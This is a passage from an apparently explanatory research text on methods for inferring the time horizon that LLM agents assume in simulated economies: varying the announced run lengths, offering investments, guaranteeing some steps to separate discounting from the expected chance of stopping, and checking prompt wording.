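One way to check what length a model assumes is to run the same economy several times, once with no stated end and then with announced lengths of, say, 10, 20, 50 and 200 steps. If the model spends 8% of its stock at the first step both when no end is stated and when it is told to expect 20 steps, it is treating the open run much like a run of 20 steps. The best share for 20 steps under the logarithmic rule would be 5%, but the comparison still works as long as the model makes similar mistakes in both runs. If the model spends 8% whatever the announced length, the researcher can't infer the length it assumes from its spending. Cognition's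 remedy for Sonnet 4.5 was an informal version of this method.

As another check, the researcher can offer the agent machines that each cost 10 units but yield different amounts per step. A machine that yields 1 unit makes a profit only if at least 11 steps follow the purchase, and one that yields half a unit needs at least 21. If an agent with linear reward buys the first and refuses the second, it behaves as if it expected between 11 and 20 more steps, assuming that it doesn't discount and that idle money doesn't grow. Repeating the offer later shows what kind of ending the agent expects. An agent that expects a fixed end should demand higher yields as the run goes on, while one that expects a constant chance of stopping should keep making the same choices.

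An impatient agent would also refuse slow investments, and answers to the questionnaires about money now or later are too inconsistent to correct for this. A researcher can separate impatience from the expectation that the run may end by guaranteeing part of the run. Suppose the researcher tells the agent that the next ten steps will take place, but nothing about what follows. The researcher then offers one unit now or a larger amount five steps later, and raises the larger amount until the agent chooses to wait. If that takes 1.29 units, the agent's discount factor is 0.95 per step, which reflects only impatience because the run is certain to last that long. The researcher repeats the offer after the guarantee has expired. If the agent now waits only for 2.19 units, it is multiplying each reward by 0.855 per step of delay. Dividing 0.855 by 0.95 gives the continuation probability the agent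 assumes, which is 0.9 per step.

A researcher can learn which ending matters to a model by changing one at a time. Shortening the text of each step delays the point at which the context window fills up. Announcing another task, or letting balances carry over into the next session, makes savings useful after the current task. If savings rise only when balances carry over, the agent was probably assuming that savings would be useless once the task ended.

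All these measurements should use more than one prompt wording. In a separate bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun replaced the story in the prompt with a plain description of the same rules. GPT-4o mini's rate of bluffing with a low number rose from 8% to 65–67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed near 59%. A model's assumed horizon could be just as sensitive to wording. For example, a prompt about a family shop may suggest a longer future than one about "a simulation", even if neither states an end.
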